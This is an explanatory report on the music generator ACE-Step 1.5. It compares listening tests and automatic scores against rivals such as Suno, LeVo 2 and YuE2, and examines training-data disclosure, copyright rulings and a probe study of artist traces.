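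The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each system a score based on its wins and losses. If two systems have scores a and b, the estimated chance that a listener prefers the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Gong and colleagues publish only the order of the systems, not their scores, so the gap between ACE-Step 1.5 and Suno v5 could be small or large. If ACE-Step 1.5 scored 0.1 below Suno v5, listeners would choose Suno's song about 52% of the time, a difference few users would notice. If it scored 1 below, they would choose Suno's song 73% of the time. Gong and colleagues also leave out the number of listeners and votes, the listeners' musical background and the languages of the songs.

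Gong and colleagues say they followed the method of Music Arena, a public website where people compare AI-generated music. Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) describe the site's precautions against bias in *Music Arena*. The site hides the length of each track and delivers both tracks at the same time, so that a faster system gains no advantage. Users must listen to at least four seconds of each before voting. Kim and colleagues also planned to release the votes and audio every month so that others could check the rankings. Gong and colleagues have released no such data from their test.

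The ACE-Step paper says the result confirms that fast generation doesn't reduce quality, but a comparison with Suno can't isolate the effect of speed.

The paper also proposes a 17-point checklist for how useful a music generator is in practice. It requires, for example, that a system run on ordinary hardware, handle anything from ten-second loops to ten-minute pieces, cover more than 50 languages and interpret terms such as "Phrygian mode". Gong and colleagues give no scores for ACE-Step or any other system. The list favours their own product, since a closed service automatically fails the hardware test, although turbo would fail the requirement to output separate tracks.

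### The LeVo 2 listening test

A competitor published a much more detailed listening test in June 2026. In *LeVo 2*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, compared their own new open model with eight other systems. They asked 20 music professionals, none of whom had worked on LeVo 2, to rate 100 Chinese and 100 English songs from each system. The systems generated complete songs from the same inputs, and the professionals rated six qualities from 1 to 10.

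| System | Overall | Melody | Arrangement | Structure | Instrument sound | Vocal sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 5.72 | 6.38 | 6.55 | 6.17 | 7.10 | 6.77 |
| Mureka v8 | 5.69 | 6.31 | 6.55 | 6.19 | 7.11 | 6.72 |
| LeVo 2 | 5.48 | 6.12 | 6.42 | 6.11 | 7.10 | 6.53 |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 5.22 | 5.87 | 6.02 | 5.60 | 6.83 | 6.49 |
| **ACE-Step 1.5** | 4.76 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.70 | 6.10 | 5.62 |
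| HeartMuLa | 4.07 | 4.94 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 5.80 | 4.98 |

Among the open models, only LeVo 2 scored higher than ACE-Step 1.5, which was nearly a point behind Suno v5 overall. The gap with Suno v5 was smallest on structure, where ACE-Step 1.5 also beat MiniMax, and largest on vocal sound (1.15 points), followed by instrument sound (1.00). AudioBox had given ACE-Step 1.5 a slightly higher production score than Suno v5, so the program's scores and the professionals' ratings differ most clearly on how the recordings sound.

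The stated margin of error is 0.05 points, so chance in the ratings can't explain such gaps. It doesn't cover differences in how the researchers set up each system. Lei and colleagues don't say which ACE-Step transformer or planner they used, and by May the choice ranged from the small early versions to the XL models. They also don't say whether the professionals knew which system had made each song.

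LeVo 2's developers had a stake in the test's outcome, which matters most for the comparison between ACE-Step and LeVo 2, the two strongest open models tested. They had less to gain from exaggerating Suno's lead, since Suno also beat LeVo 2. The StepFun test placed ACE-Step 1.5 below Suno v5 too, so listening tests by two competing groups agree on that order.

### Following the style and singing the words

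ACE-Step 1.5 did better at producing the requested kind of music. Lei and colleagues used Gemini to rate genre and mood out of ten and to check whether the requested instruments were present. Phoneme error rate measures mistakes in the lyrics.

| System | Genre | Mood | Correct instruments | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 7.93 | 8.68 | 93.06% | 12.40% |
| LeVo 2 | 6.15 | 8.72 | 88.35% | 8.55% |
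| **ACE-Step 1.5** | 7.21 | 8.35 | 89.17% | 19.35% |

ACE-Step 1.5 had the best scores of any open model for genre and instruments, though it led LeVo 2 on instruments by less than one percentage point. Lei and colleagues credit ACE-Step's more precise training labels, but those labels derive from Gemini, which was also the judge. If Gemini applies a label such as "synth-pop" differently from musicians, a model trained on its labels would tend to match Gemini's usage, which could raise its scores.

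To calculate the phoneme error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the singing, and a program compares the result with the requested lyrics sound by sound:

error rate = (wrong sounds + missing sounds + extra sounds) / sounds requested

The line "City lights never sleep" has 16 sounds. If the singer leaves out "never", four are missing, so the error rate is 4/16, or 25%. The recogniser also makes mistakes, especially with singing, so ACE-Step's 19.35% error rate doesn't mean that it sang almost one sound in five wrong.

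The measure may favour LeVo 2, because Lei and colleagues transcribed the test songs with SongPrep. Some of them had helped develop that program and had also used it to label LeVo 2's training music. They then trained LeVo 2 to reduce errors of this kind. A bias towards LeVo 2 wouldn't explain why ACE-Step did worse than Suno v5, which had no connection to SongPrep. ACE-Step 1.5 scored worse than Suno on lyrics both with its own developers' scorer and in Lei and colleagues' test.

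### Why automatic scores and listeners disagree

Six systems appear in both the launch table and the LeVo 2 study, although the songs were different.

| System | SongEval musicality (out of 5) | Professionals' overall rating (out of 10) | ACE-Step's lyric match | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 4.67 | 4.76 | 26.3 | 19.35% |
| Suno v5 | 4.62 | 5.72 | 34.2 | 12.40% |
| HeartMuLa | 4.55 | 4.07 | 28.6 | 19.88% |
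| DiffRhythm 2 | 3.79 | 2.95 | 3.8 | 11.88% |
| LeVo | 3.35 | 3.71 | −1.2 | 13.55% |
| YuE | 2.80 | 3.05 | −4.6 | 20.09% |

The same three systems rank highest in both the SongEval scores and the professionals' ratings. Their SongEval scores are within 0.12 points of each other, while the professionals' ratings for them span 1.65 points. SongEval can therefore distinguish a strong system from a weak one, but it poorly predicts which strong system people will prefer.

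Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, measured how often the song that people prefer also gets the higher automatic score. They used 1,340 votes from Music Arena and a new set of 500 pairs that their own annotators judged. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Score | Agreement with Music Arena votes | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| SongEval | 73.9% | 72.4% |
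| AudioBox production quality | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| AudioBox usefulness | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| AudioBox enjoyment | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| AudioBox complexity | 58.7% | 59.0% |

People don't always agree with one another either. When annotators judged the 500 pairs again, their choices matched the original ones about 75% of the time, so SongEval comes close to the human level. But many of the choices were easy because the pairs came from 23 systems of very different quality. When the annotators had little confidence in their choice, SongEval agreed with them only 64% of the time, and a comparison between ACE-Step 1.5 and Suno v5 is likely to include many close calls.

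A scorer can also go out of date as the music changes. AudioBox's enjoyment score matched 68% of Music Arena votes in July and August 2025 but only 55% in December. Ma and colleagues suggest that newer generators and changing tastes caused the drop. SongEval's agreement with the votes rose from 74% to 78% over the same period.

A listener who has read the prompt may judge a song differently from a program that receives only the audio. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request for "lo-fi" music, which is deliberately rough. The listener may hear the roughness as part of the style, while the program may count it as a fault.

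The lyric scores conflict even more. DiffRhythm 2 made fewer phoneme errors than Suno v5, yet ACE-Step's reward model gave it only 3.8. HeartMuLa scored 28.6 despite a much higher error rate. The reward model rates how well a whole text matches a recording, while the error rate counts individual sounds, so they may measure different things. Since they rank the open models differently, neither is enough to show which one sings lyrics most accurately.

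Correct words also don't guarantee a song that people like. When Ma and colleagues predicted that the song with fewer wrong words in a pair would be the preferred one, they were right only 60% of the time. In an experiment by Lei and colleagues, training an early version of LeVo 2 only to improve its lyrics cut the error rate from 10.59% to 8.98%, but its overall rating fell from 5.02 to 4.77.

### Rankings that test another version or leave the model out

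*CMI-RewardBench* also ranks music generators, including "acestep", which is version 1.0 because the paper cites the 2025 model. For songs made from text and lyrics, that version came 11th of 14 systems for musicality and 10th for following the request. An automatic scorer produced the ranking, so it doesn't show how listeners would rate either version.

Public arenas don't supply the missing evidence on ACE-Step 1.5. Music Arena supported the first ACE-Step when the arena opened in July 2025. Artificial Analysis includes ACE-Step 1.5 neither among the 13 systems in *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a ranking based on blind votes, nor among the 16 in its *Instrumental Leaderboard*. The company's *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says that it mainly tests models available through online services and that systems in the vocal ranking must write their own lyrics, so the model's absence is not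 a sign of poor quality.

*A Diagnostic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Cover Songs* (Liang, 2026) compared six systems on covers of five songs. The system Liang calls the ACE-Step 1.5 base model averaged 3.2 out of 5, against 4.1 for MiniMax and 4.2 for Mureka. It scored 4.2 for both staying in key and matching the requested style, but only 2.6 for arrangement and 2.0 for harmony, since a cover can stay in key and still have the wrong chords.

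Liang, who works for an AI music company, was the only rater, so these scores are one expert's opinion of five covers per system. It is also uncertain which version of ACE-Step Liang tested. Liang labels the base model and two modified models as version 1.5, but the modified models have the same names as models in *SongEcho* (2026) that were built on the 2025 version. If their label is wrong, the base model's may be too.

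### Languages other than Chinese and English

The launch table and the LeVo 2 study both cover only Chinese and English, and neither reports the two languages separately. A model that sang well in one and badly in the other could have the same average as one that was mediocre in both. SongEval may also be unreliable for other languages, because it was trained only on Chinese and English songs.

The main evidence on singing quality in the other languages on ACE-Step's list is still the vendor's blog post, which gives no scores. A proper test would need native speakers to check the words and pronunciation, because a speech recogniser could transcribe heavily accented singing correctly or make errors on clear singing in a language it handles badly.

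## What the developers say about the training data, and a test for traces of known artists

Anyone who plans to publish songs made with ACE-Step 1.5 also has to consider where its training music came from. Gong and colleagues describe the collection as "massive" and "legally compliant" on the model card, the page that accompanies the download. They list professionally licensed tracks, public-domain and royalty-free music, and synthetic recordings made from MIDI files, which store the notes of a piece but not its sound. ACE-Step's April 2026 card for the larger XL turbo model gives a shorter version of the same list.

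AMD relayed a stronger claim in its launch announcement, that the project had used "entirely" royalty-free, non-copyrighted material. This doesn't match the model card. Licensed music is normally under copyright, or nobody would need a licence for it. Royalty-free music usually is too, since the term only means that users don't pay each time they use a track. The model card may have caused the confusion, because it puts "Royalty-Free" and "No-Copyright" under one heading.

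The model card's claim doesn't establish that the developers had permission to train on all of the music. Gong and colleagues don't describe the terms of their licences, and permission to use a track in a film, for example, doesn't automatically include permission to train an AI model on it. Synthetic recordings can raise the same problem, because a computer's performance of a copyrighted tune still copies the tune. The developers also don't give the share of each kind of music in the training data.

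Those shares matter because the collection is so large. The Free Music Archive, a well-known source of free music for research, has about 106,000 tracks. Even if each track supplied ten samples, the archive would account for only about 4% of ACE-Step's 27 million. The rest would have to come from other free collections, licensed catalogues or synthetic music.

### No list of sources

In their paper, Gong and colleagues name no supplier, catalogue or licence for the training data. They don't mention an outside audit there or on the model card, and the project's website has no statement about where the music came from. Modrzejewski and colleagues, who compared 105 music systems, put ACE-Step 1.5 in a category for data that is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. Suno, Udio and 40 other systems are in the same category. Modrzejewski and colleagues stress that being in this category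 is not a finding of unlawful use.

Some developers disclose more about their training data. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the team behind Stable Audio 3 named its two sources, the licensed library AudioSparx and the sound-sharing site Freesound. The team also had an outside company check the Freesound recordings that seemed to contain music, and removed those the company identified as copyrighted. These disclosures don't prove that the team cleared every right, but they give outsiders specific claims to check.

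*MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026), a study of the range of music that ACE-Step and two other models produce, states that the training data of all three was partly commercial, but gives no source. If this is right, AMD's account is wrong, but the model card could still be correct, because developers can license commercial music.

For version 1.0, Gong and colleagues matched their transcripts to databases of published lyrics. These databases mostly cover commercially released songs, so the 2025 collection probably contained many such songs, with or without a licence. This is weaker evidence about version 1.5, because the team used its own transcriber for that version.

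### Rights in the model, the training music and the output

The MIT licence covers only one of the three activities in this table.

| Activity | Whose permission matters | Position for ACE-Step 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Using, changing or selling the model | The developers | They grant it under the MIT licence |
| Copying music to train the model | Owners of the songs and recordings | The developers say the data is legally compliant but don't list it |
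| Publishing a generated song | Owners of any existing song that it copies | The MIT licence can't grant this |

Gong and colleagues warn about accidental infringement only in the project's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, not in the model card. They attribute the risk to "stylistic similarity" and decline responsibility for copyright violations by users. Copyright generally protects melodies, lyrics and recordings but not a style, so a copied tune is a bigger risk than a similar sound.

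The warning doesn't contradict the claim about licensed data. A record company could allow ACE-Step's developers to train on a song without allowing the model's users to publish something that copies it.

A German court considered all these activities in a case about Suno. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court ruled on 31 July 2026 in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six well-known songs in the case, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

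GEMA had given Suno's model the lyrics, title and a style for each song, but no melody. Some of the results contained recognisable parts of the original music. The court concluded that the model had memorised the songs, and that a memorised song counts as a copy even if the model contains no audio file. It held Suno, not the users, responsible for the infringing output.

The judgment is not final and doesn't concern ACE-Step. If other courts followed its reasoning, distributing open weights that contained a memorised song could count as distributing a copy of the song. A disclaimer might not protect the developers. The court also found that publishing a summary of training data, as the EU's AI Act requires of some developers, does not replace a licence. A list of ACE-Step's sources would help rights holders check for their music, but wouldn't prove that the developers had permission to use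 it.

### Identifying artists from their lyrics

In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona looked for traces of well-known artists inside ACE-Step 1.5. Because the model's weights are open, they could record its internal calculations as it generated songs.

The researchers chose 100 popular artists, 20 each from pop, rock, hip-hop, R&B and country. For each artist they collected the English lyrics of 20 popular songs, leaving out remixes, covers and anything released after 2024, and disguised any mention of the artist's name. The turbo model then generated a three-minute song from each of the 2,000 sets of lyrics, with no reference recording and no description from the researchers. The planner was off in one version of the experiment, and in the other it wrote a description and chose a tempo and key based on the lyrics.

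To look for artists in the model's calculations, Vohra and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a larger model. ACE-Step's lyric encoder produces 2,048 numbers for each token, or piece of text, in the lyrics. The researchers averaged these over the whole song to get a single list of 2,048 numbers, a. The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b for each artist, and calculates a score:

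score for an artist = w·a + b

The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in *a* by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the artist with the highest score. Suppose there were only two numbers per song and two artists, with weights of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) and constants of zero. A song with the numbers (0.8, 0.3) would score 1.3 for the first artist and −0.2 for the second, so the probe would predict the first.

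A linear probe can only weight and add the model's numbers, so it succeeds only if those numbers already separate the artists fairly clearly. A more powerful classifier might identify the artist through complicated calculations of its own. The researchers trained the probe on four-fifths of the songs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every song.

| What the probe received | Correct artist |
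|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.0% |
| Word counts, with more weight on unusual words | 8.5% |
| The numbers that enter the lyric encoder | 15.3% |
| The lyric encoder's output | 34.4% |
| The lyric information as it enters the diffusion transformer | 29.2% |
| Generated audio, planner off | 10.9% |
| Generated audio, planner on | 10.1% |
| Original recordings | 44.9% |

The lyric encoder more than doubles the accuracy, from 15.3% to 34.4%. Most of the gain comes in its first five layers.

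Genre explains only a small part of this. A second probe identified the genre from the encoder's output 76.4% of the time, but someone who knew only the genre would have to guess among 20 artists and be right at most 5% of the time. When Vohra and colleagues tested each genre separately, accuracy at identifying the artist ranged from 33.8% for country to 58.5% for hip-hop. Hip-hop artists also have the most distinctive vocabularies, since word counts alone identified them 40.3% of the time.

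### Writing style as an explanation

These results do not show that ACE-Step trained on the artists' songs. The probe, not ACE-Step, learned the artists' names, using about 16 labelled songs by each artist. Someone who had never read two poets could study 16 poems by each and then make a good guess at which of them wrote a new one. Similarly, an encoder that had learned about rhyme, slang and phrasing from other songs might separate these artists by how they write.

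Vohra and colleagues argue that the encoder acquired this ability in training, because the probe did much worse on the encoder's inputs. But those inputs represent each piece of text separately, and averaging them discards word order, while the encoder can combine words into phrases and lines. A better comparison would use an ordinary language model that reads the same lyrics in full but has never been trained on music. If a probe did equally well on that model's output, there would be no reason to suspect that the encoder had learned anything about these artists from their recordings.

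The results for generated audio are harder to interpret. Vohra and colleagues trained a probe on the output of MuQ-MuLan, a network that summarises a recording as a list of numbers. The 10.9% accuracy is well above chance but far below the 44.9% for the original recordings, which also contain the artist's real voice and production. With CLAP, a more general audio network, accuracy was 4.3% for generated audio and 22.4% for the originals.

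The researchers note that neither network receives the lyrics as text, so the information must be in the sound. But the sound includes the sung lyrics. Dense lyrics produce faster singing or rapping, and some words may be recognisable in the audio. Removing the vocals before running the probe would show whether the accompaniment also differs from artist to artist.

### Matching the new songs to the originals

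Vohra and colleagues also checked whether the generated songs resembled the songs their lyrics came from. They used CLEWS, a network trained to recognise covers and other versions of the same song. For each generated song, CLEWS ranked all 2,000 original recordings by similarity.

For comparison, the last column of the table shows how often the original would reach each position if CLEWS always put the 400 songs of the right genre first, but in random order. These figures are calculated here from the size of the genres.

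| Original ranked in the top | Planner on | Planner off | Chance | Chance within the right genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 13.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 21.0% | 13.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |

With the planner on, CLEWS ranked the original in its top 10 for about 110 of the 2,000 songs, compared with 10 expected by chance. With the planner off, it did so for about 44. Similarity in genre alone could explain the 44 if CLEWS sorted songs neatly by genre, but it probably doesn't, because it is meant to ignore differences in style. Still, only the planner-on results near the top of the ranking clearly suggest a resemblance to individual songs.

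When Vohra and colleagues listened informally to some of the songs, those made with the planner seemed closer to the originals in music and structure, though the voice or instruments often differed. They suggest, as a possibility for later work to examine, that the planner's description may help the model recognise a song and reproduce parts of it from the training data.

The lyrics could also raise the number of matches. Two songs with the same words have the same sung sounds, similar line lengths and often the same order of verses and choruses. Different versions of a song usually have the same lyrics, so CLEWS may have learned to match songs partly by their words. It could then rank an original highly even if the new song had a completely different tune.

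This doesn't explain why the planner made a difference, since the lyrics were the same with and without it. But Qwen3, the language model behind the planner, was probably trained on many famous lyrics and descriptions of famous songs, so the planner might suggest a suitable style, tempo and key for a hit without having been trained on the recording. The planner can also write audio codes, which carry much of the melody, and the researchers don't say whether they used them. If they did, the resemblance could come from the codes rather than the description.

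### How to find out whether the songs were in the training data

Vohra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify whether ACE-Step had trained on any of their 2,000 songs. They chose popular older songs because these were the most likely to be in the training data. If the model card is accurate and the developers' licences didn't cover such hits, the training data may not have included any of them.

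The researchers also say ACE-Step 1.5 was trained on 1.8 million songs, while the developers report 27 million samples. The smaller figure matches the training data for version 1.0, so they probably confused the two versions. The mistake doesn't affect their measurements, but it understates how much material the model could have learned from.

Songs released after the model would be a good control. The original weights have been public since around the start of February 2026, so they can't contain anything learned from a song that first appeared later. Researchers could generate songs from the lyrics of older and newer releases by the same artists, and compare how often CLEWS finds the original. If the rates were equal, shared lyrics would be enough to explain the matches. A much lower rate for the new songs would point towards memorisation.

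The planner could bias this test, because its training data can't have covered the new songs either. The researchers could leave it off, or supply descriptions, tempos and keys in the same way for both groups. They would also need many songs, because a match rate of 5.5% would give only 11 matches among 200 new songs, too few for a reliable comparison.

New songs by the same artists would not be an adequate control for the linear probe, because the model might have learned their style from older recordings. A better control would be lyrics by people who had released no music before February 2026. If the probe separated these writers as well as it separates the famous artists, the result would not require ACE-Step to have trained on an artist's work.

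A more general test for training data starts with a written description of a song. The generator makes a new song from that description, and a classifier compares the two songs to judge whether the original was in the training data. In *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report up to 98.6% accuracy with this method on three other music generators, but they did not test ACE-Step.

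To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues needed songs that were definitely in the training data and comparable songs that were not. They took the first group from documented collections and had another AI model generate the second, with similar genres and instruments. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to distinguish human recordings from AI-generated ones. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier method did little better than guessing when it judged single songs from a large model.

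The developers could answer the question more directly by searching their collection for the 2,000 titles. A match would show that they had trained on a song, though not whether they had licensed it. They could also test for memorisation, as YuE's developers did, but Gong and colleagues report no such test in their paper. Neither ACE Studio nor StepFun appears to have replied publicly to the study.

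## From ACE-Step 1.5 XL to ACE Music v1

On 2 April 2026, two months after the launch, ACE-Step's developers released a larger diffusion transformer called XL. It works with the same three planners and comes in base, SFT and turbo versions.

### A transformer twice the size

XL has about 4 billion parameters, twice as many as the standard transformer. According to ACE-Step's model card, the main network has 32 layers instead of 24, while the lyric encoder still has eight.

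The model card lists the XL weights at 18.8 GB in bf16, a format that uses two bytes per parameter, but the files on the download page use four. The 18.8 GB figure is therefore the size on disk. Loaded in bf16, XL takes up about 9.4 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.7 GB for the standard transformer.

| Graphics memory | How XL runs |
|---|---|
| 12 GB | With one-byte weights, and with parts of the system offloaded to main memory |
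| 16 GB | With offloading |
| 20 GB | Without offloading |
| 24 GB | Without offloading, together with the largest planner |

The card says XL has "richer audio quality" than the standard turbo model but gives no measurements. In the developers' own ratings, base and SFT each move up one grade. Turbo already had the top grade, so the ratings show no gain for the version most people are likely to use.

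A larger transformer doesn't always help. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later StepFun model that also uses a diffusion transformer to turn tokens into latents. The team had transformers with 0.9, 4 and 8 billion parameters rebuild recordings from their tokens. The smallest did best on five of six measures, and the team concluded that the tokens were limiting the quality. ACE-Step's planner supplies only a tenth as many tokens per second, which leaves its transformer more to fill in, so XL could still benefit from its size. A blind comparison of the two turbo models with the same planner and prompts would show whether it does, but the developers have not published one.

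### LeVo 2

In June, Lei and colleagues released the code and full weights of LeVo 2, the open model that beat ACE-Step 1.5 in their listening test. Like YuE, it uses separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment. YuE alternates the two, which doubles the sequence length and makes it harder to keep a long song coherent.

LeVo 2 avoids this with two language models. The first plans the song in "mixed" tokens, each covering both voice and accompaniment. The second, smaller model generates a voice token and an accompaniment token in parallel for each moment. It runs a few tokens behind the first, so it has some information about what comes next. A diffusion-based decoder then produces the sound.

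Lei and colleagues put much of their effort into training the model further after its basic training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model trains on pairs of songs and learns to make the better one more likely. The first round used a fixed collection of pairs to improve lyrics and how closely the songs followed the prompt. The second used new pairs generated by the model to improve musicality. The team trained for these goals separately because training for all of them at once tends to produce a compromise.

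### Steering XL with a recording

A user can request a waltz in a text prompt but can't specify when each beat falls or how a singer phrases a line. In September, Duan, Gao and colleagues from Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published three add-on modules that let XL take such details from audio (*DiffSynth-Music*, 2026). They used the SFT version of XL and left its weights unchanged.

| Control | What the module receives | What it guides |
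|---|---|---|
| Beats | A track of 10-millisecond clicks | Timing |
| Vocals | An isolated voice | Melody and delivery |
| Accompaniment | The music without the voice | Harmony, rhythm and arrangement |
| Prosody | A plain tone that follows a singer's pitch and loudness | The tune and phrasing, with little of the words or vocal timbre |
| Reference | A ten-second excerpt | General style |

One module handles the first three controls, and prosody and reference each have their own. All three modules start as copies of the XL transformer, so they are far larger than a LoRA.

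They work through the transformer's attention, in which every position in the music has a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The transformer compares one position's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values. DiffSynth-Music adds the keys and values from the control recording to the list:

output = softmax(Q · [K song, K control]ᵀ / √d) · [V song, V control]

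Here d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Suppose a position has a match score of 1 with each of two places in the song and 2 with a click in the control track. The weights are then 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so the click has more influence than the two places combined.

The control recording contains no noise and stays the same at every refining step, so each module needs to process it only once. The program stores the resulting keys and values and reuses them at each step.

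Duan and colleagues trained the modules on about 60,000 recordings from a private collection. Software extracted the beats, voice and other controls from each recording, and the modules learned to help XL recreate the original. In tests on Mandarin and English songs, all five controls made the output follow the control audio more closely than XL did alone. This is a weak comparison for controls like beats, since XL alone has no click track to follow. The vocal control also made the lyrics more accurate. Automatic scores for music quality and prompt-following stayed about the same, rising on some measures and falling on others.

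Combining prosody with accompaniment could in principle change a song's singer while keeping its tune and arrangement. Duan and colleagues present this as a design goal that still needs to be tested separately.

### YuE2 and a less flattering benchmark

The successor to YuE also appeared in September. *YuE2* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3.6-billion-parameter model trained on about 346,000 hours of music, mainly public-domain-style CC0 recordings and synthetic songs. The paper lists ACE Studio among its institutions, and Ruibin Yuan, who led the project, is also ACE's chief scientist.

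YuE2's weights are public, but its licence rules out commercial use, unlike the MIT licence of ACE-Step 1.5. YuE2 is also slower, taking 71 seconds to generate 215 seconds of music on an RTX 4090, about three times real-time speed. Even ACE-Step 1.0 was about five times as fast as YuE2 on the same card.

To compare systems, Yuan and colleagues collected 192 requests from real users, about half in Chinese and half in English. They made two songs per request with each system and kept the one with fewer lyric errors. Their main measure was SongBench, an automatic scorer that rates seven qualities. Several of LeVo 2's developers helped create it. The table shows the six best public systems, with Suno v5 for comparison.

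| System | SongBench average | SongEval musicality | Prompt match (out of 5) | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 4.31 | 4.59 | 8.10% |
| YuE2 | 6.73 | 4.22 | 4.68 | 8.44% |
| LeVo 2 | 6.32 | 3.98 | 3.95 | 26.12% |
| MiniMax Music 3 | 6.28 | 4.04 | 4.44 | 6.27% |
| HeartMuLa | 6.25 | 4.53 | 3.49 | 10.71% |
| Muse | 6.03 | 3.74 | 4.40 | 33.42% |
| **ACE-Step 1.5** | 6.01 | 3.81 | 4.58 | 7.46% |

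ACE-Step 1.5 ranks sixth of nine public systems on SongBench. Among those systems, it ranks second at following requests, behind YuE2, and second on lyrics, behind MiniMax Music 3.

The lyric results reverse those of the LeVo 2 study, in which LeVo 2 made less than half as many errors as ACE-Step 1.5. Yuan and colleagues used different requests and a different speech recogniser, and took the best of four transcriptions. The reversal fits the suspicion that the LeVo 2 study's recogniser favoured LeVo 2.

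SongEval scores also shifted. ACE-Step 1.5 narrowly led Suno v5 for musicality in the launch table but trailed it by 0.50 points on these real requests. HeartMuLa's score hardly changed, but its developers had used SongEval in training.

Yuan and colleagues also tested XL, in its SFT version, on covers of 948 songs. They requested each song in new styles, then used CLEWS, the cover-recognition network from the study of traces of known artists, to search 10,545 recordings for other performances of the same song. The top result was one of those performances for 71.3% of YuE2's covers, 48.4% of those by SongEcho, a cover model built on ACE-Step 1.0, and 2.4% of XL's.

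XL's covers also matched the requested styles worst. A cover that doesn't follow the original tune should be easier to fit to a new style, so the low scores on both suggest a fault in XL's cover mode or in how the researchers set it up. They ran it without the planner and set the strength of the original song's influence to 0.8 out of 1.

### A plan that musicians can read

YuE2, StepAudio 3 Music and ACE Music v1 all write a musical score before they generate any sound. The first two use ABC notation, which represents music as ordinary text. Here are two invented bars for the line "City lights never sleep":

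```abc
L:1/8
M:4/4
Q:1/4=120
K:Am
"Am" A2 c2 e2 d c | "F" A8 |
```

The first four lines set the basic note length to an eighth note, the metre to 4/4, the tempo to 120 beats per minute and the key to A minor. In the last line, letters stand for notes, and lower case marks the higher octave. The number after a note multiplies its length, and the names in quotation marks are chords. The first bar has five notes for "City lights never", and the second holds one long note for "sleep".

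A user puts a D minor chord under "sleep" by changing "F" to "Dm". ACE-Step 1.5 would represent the same four seconds as 20 audio codes, none of which stands for the chord.

Both models still generate audio tokens after the score, to carry details that notation leaves out. A diffusion process then turns the result into latents.

| | ACE-Step 1.5 | YuE2 | StepAudio 3 Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable plan | Tempo, key, metre, length and description | Melody, chords, sections, tempo, key and metre | Melody, chords, bars, tempo, key and metre |
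| Audio tokens per second | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Possible values of each token | 64,000 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Audio tokens in a four-minute song | 1,200 | 6,000 | 12,000 |

The longer sequences help explain why YuE2 is slower than ACE-Step 1.5.

Few recordings come with a score, so Yuan and colleagues built a transcription program, SheetSage2, to write scores for YuE2's training songs. On vocal melodies, it scored 83 out of 100 for accuracy on a collection of pop songs and 67 on a collection of rock songs. It supports only 2/4, 3/4, 4/4, 3/8 and 6/8 time, so it can't correctly notate music in 5/4 or 7/8. It also rounds the timing of notes to quarters of a beat, which makes triplets slightly inaccurate.

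YuE2 can also make songs without a score, so experts compared songs that the same model had made with and without one, from the same requests. They preferred the song with a score in 49.3% of 211 judgements and the one without in 34.6%, and the rest were ties. If ties count as half a win for each side, songs with a score won 57.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 52.1% to 62.6%.

The finished audio followed the scores closely. When SheetSage2 transcribed YuE2's songs and experts corrected the transcriptions, the melodies were 95% similar to the planned ones and the chords 92%. Edits were less reliable. After the researchers changed some chords, the new recordings had the right chord 80% of the time in the edited passage and kept 93% of the vocal melody. YuE2 also has to regenerate the whole song after every edit, so other details can change. Repainting in ACE-Step 1.5 offers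 less musical control but leaves the rest of the recording unchanged.

Providing a musical score can also constrain the model. In the cover test, YuE2's SongBench musicality rating was 5.10 with the original melody and chords, 5.49 with the melody alone and 5.69 with no musical score. The original chords may not suit the new style.

Feng and colleagues haven't yet measured how faithfully StepAudio 3 Music plays its scores. Four of them, including Yuan, work at ACE, so the same people contributed to all three models. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) calls the method ACE's original solution in *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026). But YuE2 had used it publicly two months earlier, and the YuE2 paper credits Seed-Music, a closed system from 2024, with turning scores into songs.

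Language models can also edit these scores. 量子位 reports that ACE had Anthropic's Claude research eight well-known Chinese pop songs, arrange their choruses into an 88-bar score with a common key and tempo, and send it to ACE Music to produce a five-minute medley.

### ACE Music v1 against Suno v6

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September. Shulman (2026) says in *Introducing v6* that the company developed them with Warner Music Group, BMG and other music industry partners. Experts in the YuE2 study preferred Suno v6 to YuE2 by 59.3% to 31.6%, even though the researchers had picked YuE2's best song from eight attempts. YuE2 scored higher than Suno v6 on SongBench, but the researchers had also used SongBench to choose the songs. The experts preferred YuE2 and the older Suno v5 about equally often, at 40.4% and 39.9%.

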